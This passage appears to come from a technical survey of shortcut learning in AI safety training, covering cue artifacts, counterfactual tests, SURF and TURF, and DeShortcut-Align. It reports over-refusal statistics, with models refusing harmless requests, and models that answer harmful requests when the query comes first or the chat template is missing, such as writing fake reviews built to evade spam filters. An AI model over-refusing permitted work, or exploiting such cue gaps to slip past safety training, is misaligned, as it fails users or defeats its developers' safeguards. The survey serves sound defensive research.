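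Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found both outcomes in the same dataset. They studied benchmarks in which a judge model reads the log of an AI agent's failed run and has to name the faulty step. The task isn't about safety, but the data contain a typical construction artifact. One benchmark's builders created faults by inserting an extra instruction into the agent's prompt at one step and letting the run continue. In the logs of ALFAgent, an agent for text games, the steps after the fault contain no written reasoning. Choosing the last step with reasoning therefore finds the fault in 310 of 311 runs, regardless of what the reasoning says.

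Xu and Gao tested whether judges used this cue by filling the empty steps with reasoning about the task. The reasoning then continued to the end of the run, but the fault stayed where it was.

| Judge | Accuracy on the original logs | Points lost after the change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on these logs (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 30.9 and 35.7 |
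| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned on these logs (two runs) | 99.7–100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |

The added text could have confused the judges even if they had never relied on the cue, so the experiment included two controls. The same text lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 4.5 points before fine-tuning. It lowered the score by 9.0 points for a simple classifier that reads each step separately and so can't detect where the reasoning stops. Xu and Gao conclude that the text itself explains at most 9 points of the drop. The fine-tuned judges had learned the artifact, while the two general models, which were not trained on these logs, hardly used it.

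The choice of measure also affects how much cue dependence a test detects. Of the answers the fine-tuned judges had originally given at the old last step with reasoning, at most 8.4% moved to the new one. Their wrong answers were scattered over the steps after the fault. Most of the dependence showed up as a loss of accuracy, so counting only the answers that followed the cue would have missed it.

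### Counterfactual pairs for a safety model

The same approach works for the invented prompts. A developer takes new harmful and harmless queries and puts each one both before and after its document. The four rules that fit the original data now give different responses:

| Rule | Harmful, last | Harmful, first | Harmless, last | Harmless, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if harmful | Refuse | Refuse | Answer | Answer |
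| Refuse if last | Refuse | Answer | Refuse | Answer |
| Refuse if harmful or last | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Answer |
| Refuse only if harmful and last | Refuse | Answer | Answer | Answer |

A real model will rarely match one row exactly. Suppose a model refuses 98% of prompts with a harmful query last, 70% with a harmful query first, 20% with a harmless query last and 2% with a harmless query first. Moving the query from last to first then lowers the refusal rate by 28 percentage points if the query is harmful and 18 if it is harmless. Replacing a harmful query with a harmless one lowers the rate by 78 points in the last position and 68 in the first. This model recognises harm but also uses position, and it would answer 30% of the harmful queries that come first.

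Some responses would change even if the model used no shortcut, because models often sample their wording at random and any edit can change the output. Running the unchanged prompt twice measures the first effect. A matched control measures the second with a similar edit that leaves the suspected cue alone, like the non-refusing sentences in the guard-model experiment. If the control edit changes 6% of the responses and editing the cue changes 28%, the cue accounts for roughly 22 percentage points.

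A developer also needs pairs in which the right response differs between the two members, because a model that refuses everything passes any test that checks only whether the two responses match. The role-swap test for prompt injection used such pairs.

Deleting a word such as "kill" is a poor test because the right response may change too. Joshi and colleagues recommend keeping the word and changing its context, so that it appears in both harmful and harmless requests. But the new context can introduce other difficulties. They tested the language model RoBERTa-large on sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. It scored 56.2% on pairs from HANS, a test for reliance on word overlap, but 93.6% on similar pairs from the ordinary test data. The HANS sentences use constructions that are rare in the training data, so unfamiliar grammar probably explains part of the low score. A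 safety test full of contrived harmless uses of "kill" could similarly make a model seem more reliant on the word than it is.

### Data from a new source

Counterfactual pairs test only the cues that somebody has thought of. Data from a generator or template family not used in training can expose other cues, because a different process is unlikely to leave exactly the same regularities.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this test to linear probes that detect malicious prompts from a language model's activations. The data came from 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. In ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets before splitting them, a probe in Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUC of 0.996. The AUC was 0.997 on the datasets' official test sets. Fomin then trained on all the datasets except one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC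 fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so recognising the source was enough to label their prompts correctly. A separate classifier could identify the source from the model's activations 96.6% of the time. This shortcut can't fully explain the drop in accuracy, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points among datasets that contain both classes.

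Some of the drop may have nothing to do with shortcuts. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, leaving it out also removes the probe's only chance to learn that attack. The same doubt applies to Fomin's method for finding the features responsible. It compares a feature's weight in the full classifier with its weight when one dataset is missing:

retention = smallest value of (weight without dataset i) / (weight with all datasets)

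If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.3 when a collection of emails is missing, its retention is 0.15, and the feature depends heavily on that collection. By this measure, 28–44% of the most important features were shortcuts. But a feature that detects a real attack found in only one dataset would also have low retention.

A developer who generates the data can test whether a guard model recognizes harm or relies on stylistic cues by varying the generator and the kind of harm independently. Suppose the guard is right on 98% of prompts when both are familiar, 93% when only the kind of harm is new, and 78% when only the generator is new. The drop to 78% suggests that the guard relies on the old generator's style. Human raters should first confirm that the new generator's prompts are no harder to judge.

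The mix of sources in a test can also hide such a weakness. In another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, a simple classifier given only the words of a single turn tied with GPT-4.1, each finding 82 of 163 faults. The classifier found 65.7% of the artificially injected faults but only 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. The tie therefore depended on the share of injected faults in the test. For the same reason, safety benchmarks that combine synthetic and real prompts should report results for each separately.

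*Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of injection detectors, describes an evaluation protocol that tests detectors on datasets left out of their training, removes duplicates across datasets, and sets the detection threshold to give a low false alarm rate. The study's own tests include NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, so a detector can't do well just by flagging more prompts.

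### Searching for unknown cues

When performance falls on new data, the developer must still find which cue is responsible. Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF (Surfacing Unintended Response Failures) that searches for prompts that make a model misbehave. It needs only the model's responses and a written description of the failure, such as refusing a harmless request.

SURF starts with a list of prompt attributes, such as "The query is in Russian", taken from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data. In each round, a language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five attributes. The target model responds, and another model scores the failures from 0 to 100. SURF keeps the worst cases and gives each attribute a weight equal to the sum of their scores:

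w(a) = Σ sⱼ, over the saved prompts j that have attribute a

An attribute that appears in three saved prompts with scores of 90, 80 and 70 gets a weight of 240, while one that appears in a single prompt with a score of 90 gets a weight of 90. The next round draws the first attribute more often, so the search moves towards combinations that cause trouble.

Murray and colleagues ran about 15 searches in parallel for each behaviour and examined 75 of the resulting prompts per model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini each refused a harmless request in all 75 cases. Tülu 3 did so in 97% of cases, Gemini 3 in 13% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 1%. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers.

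These figures don't estimate how often the models refuse harmless requests, because SURF searches specifically for refusals. At the typical settings, 15 searches of 20 rounds produce 108,000 prompts, so a model that wrongly refused one in 1,000 of them would produce more than enough failures to fill all 75 places. A low figure could mean that the search missed the model's weak points. Claude Opus 4.5 helped to score the responses, at least for one of the other behaviours, and it could be lenient towards refusals it would make itself.

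To check whether the failures recurred with different wording, the researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each search 20 times and drew 100 responses to each version. Except in the search for misplaced mathematics, the average failure rate was generally in the tens of percent, only slightly below the rate for the original wording. SURF therefore finds reproducible errors, and their shared attributes can help researchers choose which cue to test with counterfactual pairs.

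### Tracing a failure to the training data

TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), a second tool by Murray and colleagues, starts from a failure and looks for its source in the training data. In preparation, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every response, and the tool groups similar prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. The search itself has four steps:

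1. One model describes the faulty response without knowing what was wrong with it, and another picks out the descriptions that best explain the failure.
2. TURF finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data.
3. It counts how often each cluster of prompt descriptions occurs among the prompts that led to those responses.
4. It names as the likely trigger the feature of the failing prompt with the highest count.

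In one case, the model responded to the prompt "Explain mergesort in 10 words or less, no code" with a long answer that included code. Of the 1,000 matches, 847 came from prompts that mentioned a programming concept, 312 from prompts that mentioned Python, and 3 from prompts in Korean, so the mention of a programming concept is the likely trigger.

The count is the number of similar responses that followed prompts with the feature. Whether a model can use the feature as a cue depends instead on the share of prompts with the feature that received such a response. If the training data also contained many programming questions with plain answers, a count of 847 would be much less suspicious. A low count can also mislead. For Tülu 3's responses claiming that its developer had made other companies' models, the top feature had only 212 matches, but the dataset contains only 220 prompts about the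 model's identity. A developer can use TURF to find a suspicious feature, check the association with the z statistic, and then retrain without the suspicious examples to test whether they cause the behavior, as the researchers did for the questions about inventions.

### Scoring individual words

Liu and colleagues look for cues inside single prompts. They take a harmful request that a reasoning model refuses, hide one token at a time behind a neutral mask, and measure how much this changes the probability of the same refusal. Their token sensitivity score for token xᵢ is

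TSS(xᵢ) = | (1/|A|) Σₜ [ log π(yₜ | X with xᵢ masked, r, earlier y) − log π(yₜ | X, r, earlier y) ] |

X is the prompt, r is the model's reasoning before the refusal, the y's are the tokens of the refusal, and |A| is the number of those tokens. The researchers calculate the score with none, part and all of the chat template, then average the results. If hiding a word lowers the average log-probability of the refusal's tokens from −0.1 to −1.3, the score is 1.2, which means the tokens have become about 3.3 times less likely on average.

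A high score only marks a word as a candidate shortcut, because even a model that understands harm perfectly should change its response when the word that makes a request harmful is hidden. Liu and colleagues use the high-scoring words to write harmless requests, and a refusal of one of these is better evidence of a shortcut. Because the formula takes an absolute value, the score also doesn't show whether a word made refusal more or less likely.

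Low scores don't rule out reliance on a cue either. If a prompt contains two alarming words, hiding one may change little because the other remains. Computing the score also leaves the model's original reasoning in place. If that reasoning already includes a judgement that the request is dangerous, refusal may stay likely even after the word that prompted the judgement is hidden.

### Why separability is not enough

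Researchers could save work by measuring in advance how easily a model could fit a dataset with a shortcut. One candidate measure is linear separability, which is how well a linear classifier can use a model's activations to tell two sets of inputs apart. But Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Safety Offset Learning* that separability was at its ceiling in every condition they compared, so it could not distinguish datasets that offered an easy shortcut from those that didn't.

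Fomin's source classifier has the same limitation. Its 96.6% accuracy shows that the activations contain information about where a prompt came from, but the model may not use that information in its decisions. Wang, Hu and colleagues know of no measure that predicts how available shortcuts will be in an arbitrary dataset, so developers still have to train the model and test it.

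## Changing the data and the training objective

Once a test has shown that a model relies on a cue, the developer has to remove that reliance without making the model less safe or less useful. Some repairs target one known cue, such as moving half of the injected instructions, adding matched harmless requests, or switching off the parts of a guard model that react to refusals. More general repairs differ in what the developer has to know beforehand:

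| Repair | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|
| Randomise every feature the pipeline sets | Nothing about which feature is the cue |
| Cross features with both labels | Which features might be cues |
| Edit examples to change the label | What makes a request harmful |
| Filter out easy examples | Nothing about the cue, but the data must contain exceptions to it |
| Reweight or train for the worst group | The value of the cue in every example |
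| Mask the cue during training | Which tokens carry it |

### Crossing and randomising features

In the 1,000 invented prompts, harmful queries always came last and harmless ones first. Suppose the pipeline also put the harmful queries in encyclopaedia text and the harmless ones in short stories. A crossed design uses every combination of position, filler and label equally often, which makes eight cells of 125 prompts:

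| Position and filler | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First, encyclopaedia | 125 | 125 |
| First, story | 125 | 125 |
| Last, encyclopaedia | 125 | 125 |
| Last, story | 125 | 125 |

Of the 500 prompts with the query last, 250 are now harmful, as are 250 of the 500 with encyclopaedia text, so neither feature predicts the label. The two together don't predict it either, because every row has as many harmful prompts as harmless ones.

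Balancing each feature separately would not achieve this. A builder could fill only four cells with 250 prompts each: harmful queries last in encyclopaedia text, harmful queries first in a story, harmless queries first in encyclopaedia text, and harmless queries last in a story. Neither position nor filler alone would predict the label better than chance, but the two together would predict it perfectly.

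Crossing also doesn't remove correlations between the label and features missing from the list. If the generating prompt specified more detail for harmful queries, they might all have more than 20 words while the harmless ones had fewer. That difference would appear in all four rows, and a model could still label all 1,000 queries correctly by counting words.

Adding every feature to the list soon becomes impractical. Each two-valued feature doubles the number of cells, so ten features and the label would need 2,048 cells, too many for 1,000 prompts to fill. The builder can instead set each feature at random, independently of the label. Chance will leave small imbalances. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, the share of prompts that end with the query will typically differ by about three percentage points between the two groups.

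Randomising works even for features nobody suspects, provided the pipeline sets them. It doesn't affect features that arise as a language model writes, such as the opening phrases it uses most often.

Some cues are weak evidence of harm, and crossing removes that evidence. For instance, training on a fully crossed set would not teach a model to treat role-play as a sign of harm, even if role-play requests were harmful more often than others in real use. A developer may accept this loss to keep the model from refusing harmless role-play requests, but should make that choice deliberately.

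### Editing examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked people to edit texts so that the correct label changed, while changing as little else as possible. Training on both the original and the edited texts is called counterfactual augmentation.

For safety data, an editor could take a harmful request and change only the words that make it harmful. The two versions would then have the same length, position, opening words and filler. The editor has to understand harm but doesn't need a list of cues, so this method can remove the word-count cue that crossing left in.

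However, edits can create new cues, such as the words "legally and securely" that GPT-4o added to the filing cabinet request. If most edited prompts contained such words, a model could learn to answer any request that includes them. Adding the same words to some requests that remain harmful would break the link between the words and harmless requests.

Minimal edits can also leave an alarming word only in refused prompts, as in Qwen3Guard's pair about a bomb and a cake. Some pairs therefore need to keep the word in both prompts and change the words around it.

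### Filtering and reweighting

AFLite, a method from *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020), removes examples that are too easy. It repeatedly trains simple classifiers on random parts of a dataset, tests them on the rest, and discards the examples they most often classify correctly. The developer doesn't have to specify a cue in advance, but the method assumes that easy examples are easy because of an artifact.

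Suppose that, of the 1,000 prompts, 450 have a harmful query in last place, 450 have a harmless one in first place, and 50 of each label have the query in the other position. If the simple classifiers rely on position, they classify 900 prompts correctly. Discarding 800 of these, half from each label, leaves 50 prompts for each combination of position and label. Position no longer predicts the label, but the developer has lost four fifths of the data.

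In the original version, position matched the label in every example, so filtering can't help because there are no exceptions to keep. Filtering could also remove the most plainly harmful requests, since a simple classifier may get those right.

Reweighting keeps all the prompts. The developer gives each of the 100 exceptions nine times the weight of an ordinary prompt, so each of the four combinations has the same total weight. Unlike AFLite, reweighting requires the developer to know the cue and record its value for every prompt.

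### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a rule can do well while failing on a small group of examples. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), which Feng and colleagues cite in their study of guard models. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, solves

min over θ of max over g of E[ ℓ(θ; x, y) ], with (x, y) drawn from group g

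Here θ stands for the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss on one example, and each group g is a combination of label and cue, such as harmful queries that appear first. Training lowers the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss.

In the set with 100 exceptions, the position rule makes errors on 10% of all prompts but on 100% of the harmful queries that come first. A rule about harm that made errors on 12% of every group would have a higher average error than the position rule, but its worst-group error would be 12% instead of 100%.

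This only works with the right group labels. If the developer groups the prompts by harm alone, the position rule has a 10% error rate in both groups and still beats the rule about harm. Group labels are easy to get for features that the pipeline sets, since it can record them. For a feature such as tone, somebody has to annotate every prompt, and the developer would only arrange that if they already suspected tone was a shortcut. If a combination never occurs in the data, there is no loss to minimise for it.

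A large model can also memorise the 100 exceptions. The loss is then close to zero in all four groups, so taking the maximum no longer favours the rule about harm. Sagawa and colleagues therefore emphasise regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit individual examples.

### How DeShortcut-Align works

Liu and colleagues designed DeShortcut-Align to reduce reliance on two kinds of cue, alarming words and the chat template. A developer has to specify the template tokens, but the method finds the words itself:

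1. It ranks the tokens of a harmful prompt by their token sensitivity scores and keeps the top 15, or at most half of the tokens in a short prompt.
2. GPT-4o writes a harmless request that contains these words, for example about studying an attack or defending against it.
3. DeepSeek-R1 writes a helpful answer, and the new pair joins the training data. For supervised fine-tuning, this added 627 harmless prompts to 1,000 harmful ones.
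4. During training, each harmful prompt passes through the model a second time, with the template masked so that the model can't attend to it.

Both passes have the same target response y, so the loss on a harmful prompt is

L = −log π_θ(y | X) − α log π_θ(y | X_cf)

X is the prompt with its template, X_cf is the same prompt with the template masked, and α, the weight on the masked pass, is 0.5. If the loss is 0.2 in the normal pass and 1.4 in the masked pass, the total is 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.9. The masked pass contributes 0.7 of that, so the model can reduce the total most by learning to respond safely without the template.

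In reinforcement learning, GPT-4o scores the responses, rewarding refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. The masked pass applies only when a response scores above 0.8, to avoid reinforcing bad responses. A cap keeps the extra loss from overwhelming the main objective.

During supervised fine-tuning, however, the masked pass uses only harmful prompts. The template is therefore missing only when the training example is a safe response to a harmful request, so the model could learn to refuse whenever the template is missing. If the masked pass also used harmless prompts, both kinds of prompt would appear with and without the template. The over-refusal results don't compare prompts with and without the template, so they can't rule out this new shortcut.

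### What the two parts contribute

Liu and colleagues tested each part separately on the 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Safety is the share of responses to harmful requests that are safe when the template is used, and the template gap is how far that share falls without it. Reasoning is the average score on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge.

| Training | Safety | Template gap | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
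|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 46.4% | 1.2 | 1.7% | 67.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 90.2% | 12.8 | 48.7% | 62.1% |
| With contrastive prompts only | 85.9% | 14.4 | 28.0% | 63.2% |
| With masking only | 91.1% | 4.8 | 48.0% | 60.7% |
| With both | 86.1% | 3.6 | 33.7% | 62.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99.9% | 6.5 | 74.3% | 63.9% |
| With contrastive prompts only | 98.4% | 12.9 | 28.7% | 65.1% |
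| With masking only | 99.3% | 2.6 | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| With both | 97.1% | 3.6 | 31.0% | 65.8% |

The contrastive prompts mainly reduce over-refusal, and masking mainly reduces the template gap. With reinforcement learning, adding only the contrastive prompts nearly doubled the gap. The model may have relied more on the template once the words became less useful as cues. The gap may also have grown simply because the model refused less often, since a model that refuses nearly everything can show only a small gap.

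The gap can shrink because safety with the template falls, which isn't an improvement. After reinforcement learning, the full method lowered safety with the template from 99.9% to 97.1%, while safety without it stayed at 93.4%, so nearly all of the narrowing came from the drop. After supervised fine-tuning, safety without the template rose from 77.4% to 82.5%, but a drop in safety with the template accounted for 44% of the narrowing.

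Results from other models are better evidence for the method. In Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, safety rose from 86.1% to 92.9% without the template but fell by 1.3 points with it. Liu and colleagues repeated supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-1.7B with three random seeds. On average, safety rose from 61.5% to 73.3% without the template and stayed at about 85% with it.

The contrastive prompts seem to have caused most of the drop in safety, since masking alone didn't lower safety after supervised fine-tuning. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the full method reduced safety from 95.4% to 88.6% after supervised fine-tuning and from 99.5% to 95.0% after reinforcement learning. Learning to answer requests that contain alarming words evidently also made the models answer some harmful requests.

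The effect on general ability varied. After supervised fine-tuning, the full method slightly raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average reasoning score but lowered its score on MMLU, the knowledge test, from 46.5% to 40.6%. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.7 points higher on average after reinforcement learning than before any safety training. Almost all of the gain came from MMLU, and the other three scores changed by less than a point. Increasing the weight of the masked pass fivefold in reinforcement learning halved the 7-billion-parameter model's template gap but lowered its mathematics score from 92.4% to 88.6%.

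One control used words picked at random from the same harmful prompts instead of the most sensitive words. With only the contrastive prompts added to supervised fine-tuning, over-refusal fell from 48.7% to 35.3% with random words and to 28.0% with sensitive ones. About two thirds of the improvement therefore didn't depend on identifying the sensitive words. However, using the sensitive words preserved more safety (85.9% compared with 80.2%).

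Liu and colleagues also wrote harmless counterparts for 150 harmful prompts, keeping the sensitive words. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model responded safely to 98.7% of the harmful prompts but refused 94.7% of the harmless ones. With DeShortcut-Align, it responded safely to 98.0% of the harmful prompts and refused 32.7% of the harmless ones. This is a much better separation of the two kinds of request, but the same procedure produced both these test prompts and the contrastive training prompts, so some of the gain could come from recognising GPT-4o's way of making a request harmless.

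The method also improved resistance to three kinds of jailbreak. Liu and colleagues take this as confirmation that the model had not switched to other shortcuts, but a model can resist these attacks and still rely on another cue. They acknowledge in their list of limitations that the method doesn't address cues from position, response style or dataset-specific artifacts.

### Training a model to agree with itself

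The masked pass is a form of consistency training, which encourages a model to respond the same way to different versions of an input or across repeated attempts. Many of these methods use the model's own responses as targets, so they don't need human labels. However, a model can also be consistent by always following a cue.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven of these methods on models they had deliberately given one of four faults. For one fault, they trained models to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews in which the positive reviews mentioned the ambiance and the negative ones didn't. They then tested the models on 4,279 reviews with the opposite pattern. On average, the models' ratings followed the mention of ambiance rather than the sentiment in about 40% of these reviews.

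Five of the methods then had each model label more reviews and trained it on those labels. They differ in how they produce a label, for example by taking the most confident of three answers or by asking the model to revise a draft. In models with up to 20 billion parameters, cue use fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average. In 70-billion-parameter models, it fell in nine of ten runs and by 25.5 points on average, but those ten runs used only two starting models and one random seed.

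A simple calculation shows when choosing among a model's own answers can help. Let η(s) be the probability that an answer with confidence score s follows the cue. If the method picks the highest-scoring of several answers, then

P(chosen answer follows the cue) = E[ η(highest score) ]

Suppose half of a model's answers have a high confidence score, and 60% of those follow the cue, compared with 40% of the low-scoring answers. A random answer then follows the cue 50% of the time. The higher-scoring of two random answers has a high score 75% of the time, so it follows the cue 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55% of the time. Training on answers chosen this way would reinforce the model's reliance on the cue. If high-scoring answers followed the cue less often than low-scoring ones, the same method would weaken that reliance.

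Africa and Mani found that η was nearly flat in most of their settings, so choosing among answers made little difference. They attribute most of the effects on the other faults to the change in the training text itself.

The remaining two methods use pairs of prompts with and without a known trigger, which makes them more like DeShortcut-Align. The first, which trains the model to give matching outputs for each pair, reduced cue use in 14 of 20 runs, by 13.2 points on average. The second, which matches internal activations instead, increased cue use by an average of 9.5 points. Neither result was statistically significant. Across all four faults, the models trained for matching outputs averaged 26% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, so they may have followed the cue less because they had lost the ability to do the task.

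Consistency training had clearer effects on other faults, and in about three quarters of runs it made models agree with users' mistakes more often. DeShortcut-Align has some protection against reinforcing bad behaviour because its targets are safe demonstrations or responses that have passed a judge, but this protection depends on how accurate that judgement is.

### Choosing data by interpretable features

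Developers might also reduce shortcuts by selecting training data for its content. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. Some of these correspond to recognisable subjects, such as biological weapons. Each feature j receives the score

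Score(j) = log[ p_safety / (1 − p_safety) ] − log[ p_general / (1 − p_general) ]

where p is the share of prompts that activate the feature in a safety dataset or a general one. A feature active in 20% of safety prompts and 2% of general prompts scores about 2.5. The method treats every feature with a positive score as related to safety, then repeatedly picks the prompt that adds the most new features per word.

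Dividing by the number of words keeps the method from favouring long prompts, which activate more features. Without this step, selection can give a dataset a stronger length bias than its source had. In one comparison, models trained on data selected without the division gave unsafe responses to 5.8% of the plainly harmful requests in HarmEval, compared with 1.7% after random selection and 0.6% with the division.

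The resulting dataset, LIS, has 1,200 harmful prompts and 1,200 harmless ones. To produce the harmless prompts, Gemini 3.0 Flash rewrote existing ones until a guard model flagged them, while a judge checked that they remained harmless. The table shows results for a Llama 3.1 model with basic instruction training:

| Safety training data | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
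| LIS, 2,400 prompts | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Only feature-selected harmful prompts, 2,400 | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Random harmful prompts from TRIDENT-Edge, 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| WildJailbreak, 262,000 harmful and harmless prompts | 10.8% | 28.5% |

LIS gave a better balance than a dataset about a hundred times larger. But the feature-selected harmful prompts did little better than random ones on safety and caused slightly more over-refusal. Most of the advantage over the random set therefore seems to come from the harmless half of LIS. Feature selection did halve unsafe responses to one set of disguised requests in a separate comparison using 1,200 prompts from another TRIDENT set.

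None of these tests changes a cue while keeping the request fixed, so they don't show whether the models rely less on shortcuts. The method could even preserve an artifact, because its score, like the z statistic for words, measures only an association with the dataset. Li and colleagues acknowledge that features with positive scores may have nothing to do with safety. For instance, safety datasets often use academic role-play, so the method counts a feature for academic positions as safety-related.

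LIS may also have its own artifact. Its harmful prompts come from an existing dataset, while Gemini rewrote all the harmless ones, so Gemini's style could predict the label. Training a classifier on style alone could test this.

### Reasoning from a written policy

A model that works through a written safety policy before it responds might rely less on surface cues. In deliberative alignment, a strong reasoning model receives a prompt and the relevant policy, then writes its reasoning and a response. The developer then trains another model to produce the same reasoning and response from the prompt alone. But the reasoning could still start from a surface cue, for example if the model applies the weapons policy to any request that mentions a weapon.

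In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models this way, using reasoning from several stronger ones. The trained models still gave unsafe responses, although for many of the prompts where they failed, more than half of eight attempts were safe. The activations for unsafe responses were closer to those of the original model than the activations for safe responses were. Choosing the response least similar to the original model reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. This suggests that some unsafe behaviour remains after the training, but attack success doesn't show which features of a prompt cause it.

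In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue that training on direct refusals causes shortcuts. After they trained Llama-3.1-8B on such refusals, it resisted ordinary harmful requests but often failed on disguised ones. When they sampled up to 128 responses and counted an attack as successful only if every response was unsafe, attack success fell by 60% on average. They conclude that the model had the knowledge it needed but didn't use it consistently.

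However, that measure is very easy to satisfy. A model that responds safely only 3% of the time would produce at least one safe response in 128 attempts about 98% of the time. The result shows that the model could respond safely, but not that a shortcut prevented it from doing so.

Wang and colleagues then trained models to reason under guidelines, which improved the models' resistance to disguised requests. The guidelines are instructions to take more reasoning steps, reflect on them and give the reasoning a safety score. They don't define which requests are harmful, so the experiment doesn't test a written policy.

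One comparison by Liu and colleagues does measure a cue. STAR-1, a model trained on reasoning based on written policies, had a template gap of 15.4 points, compared with 12.8 for a model trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. STAR-1 refused 35.0% of harmless requests, while the other model refused 48.7%. The two models may also differ in other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of using written policies.

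In one example, a user asked STAR-1 for fake reviews praising a phone repair shop and criticising its rival. With the template, the model cited the policy on misinformation in its reasoning and refused. It helped when the template was absent, reasoning about how to make the reviews convincing enough to avoid spam filters.
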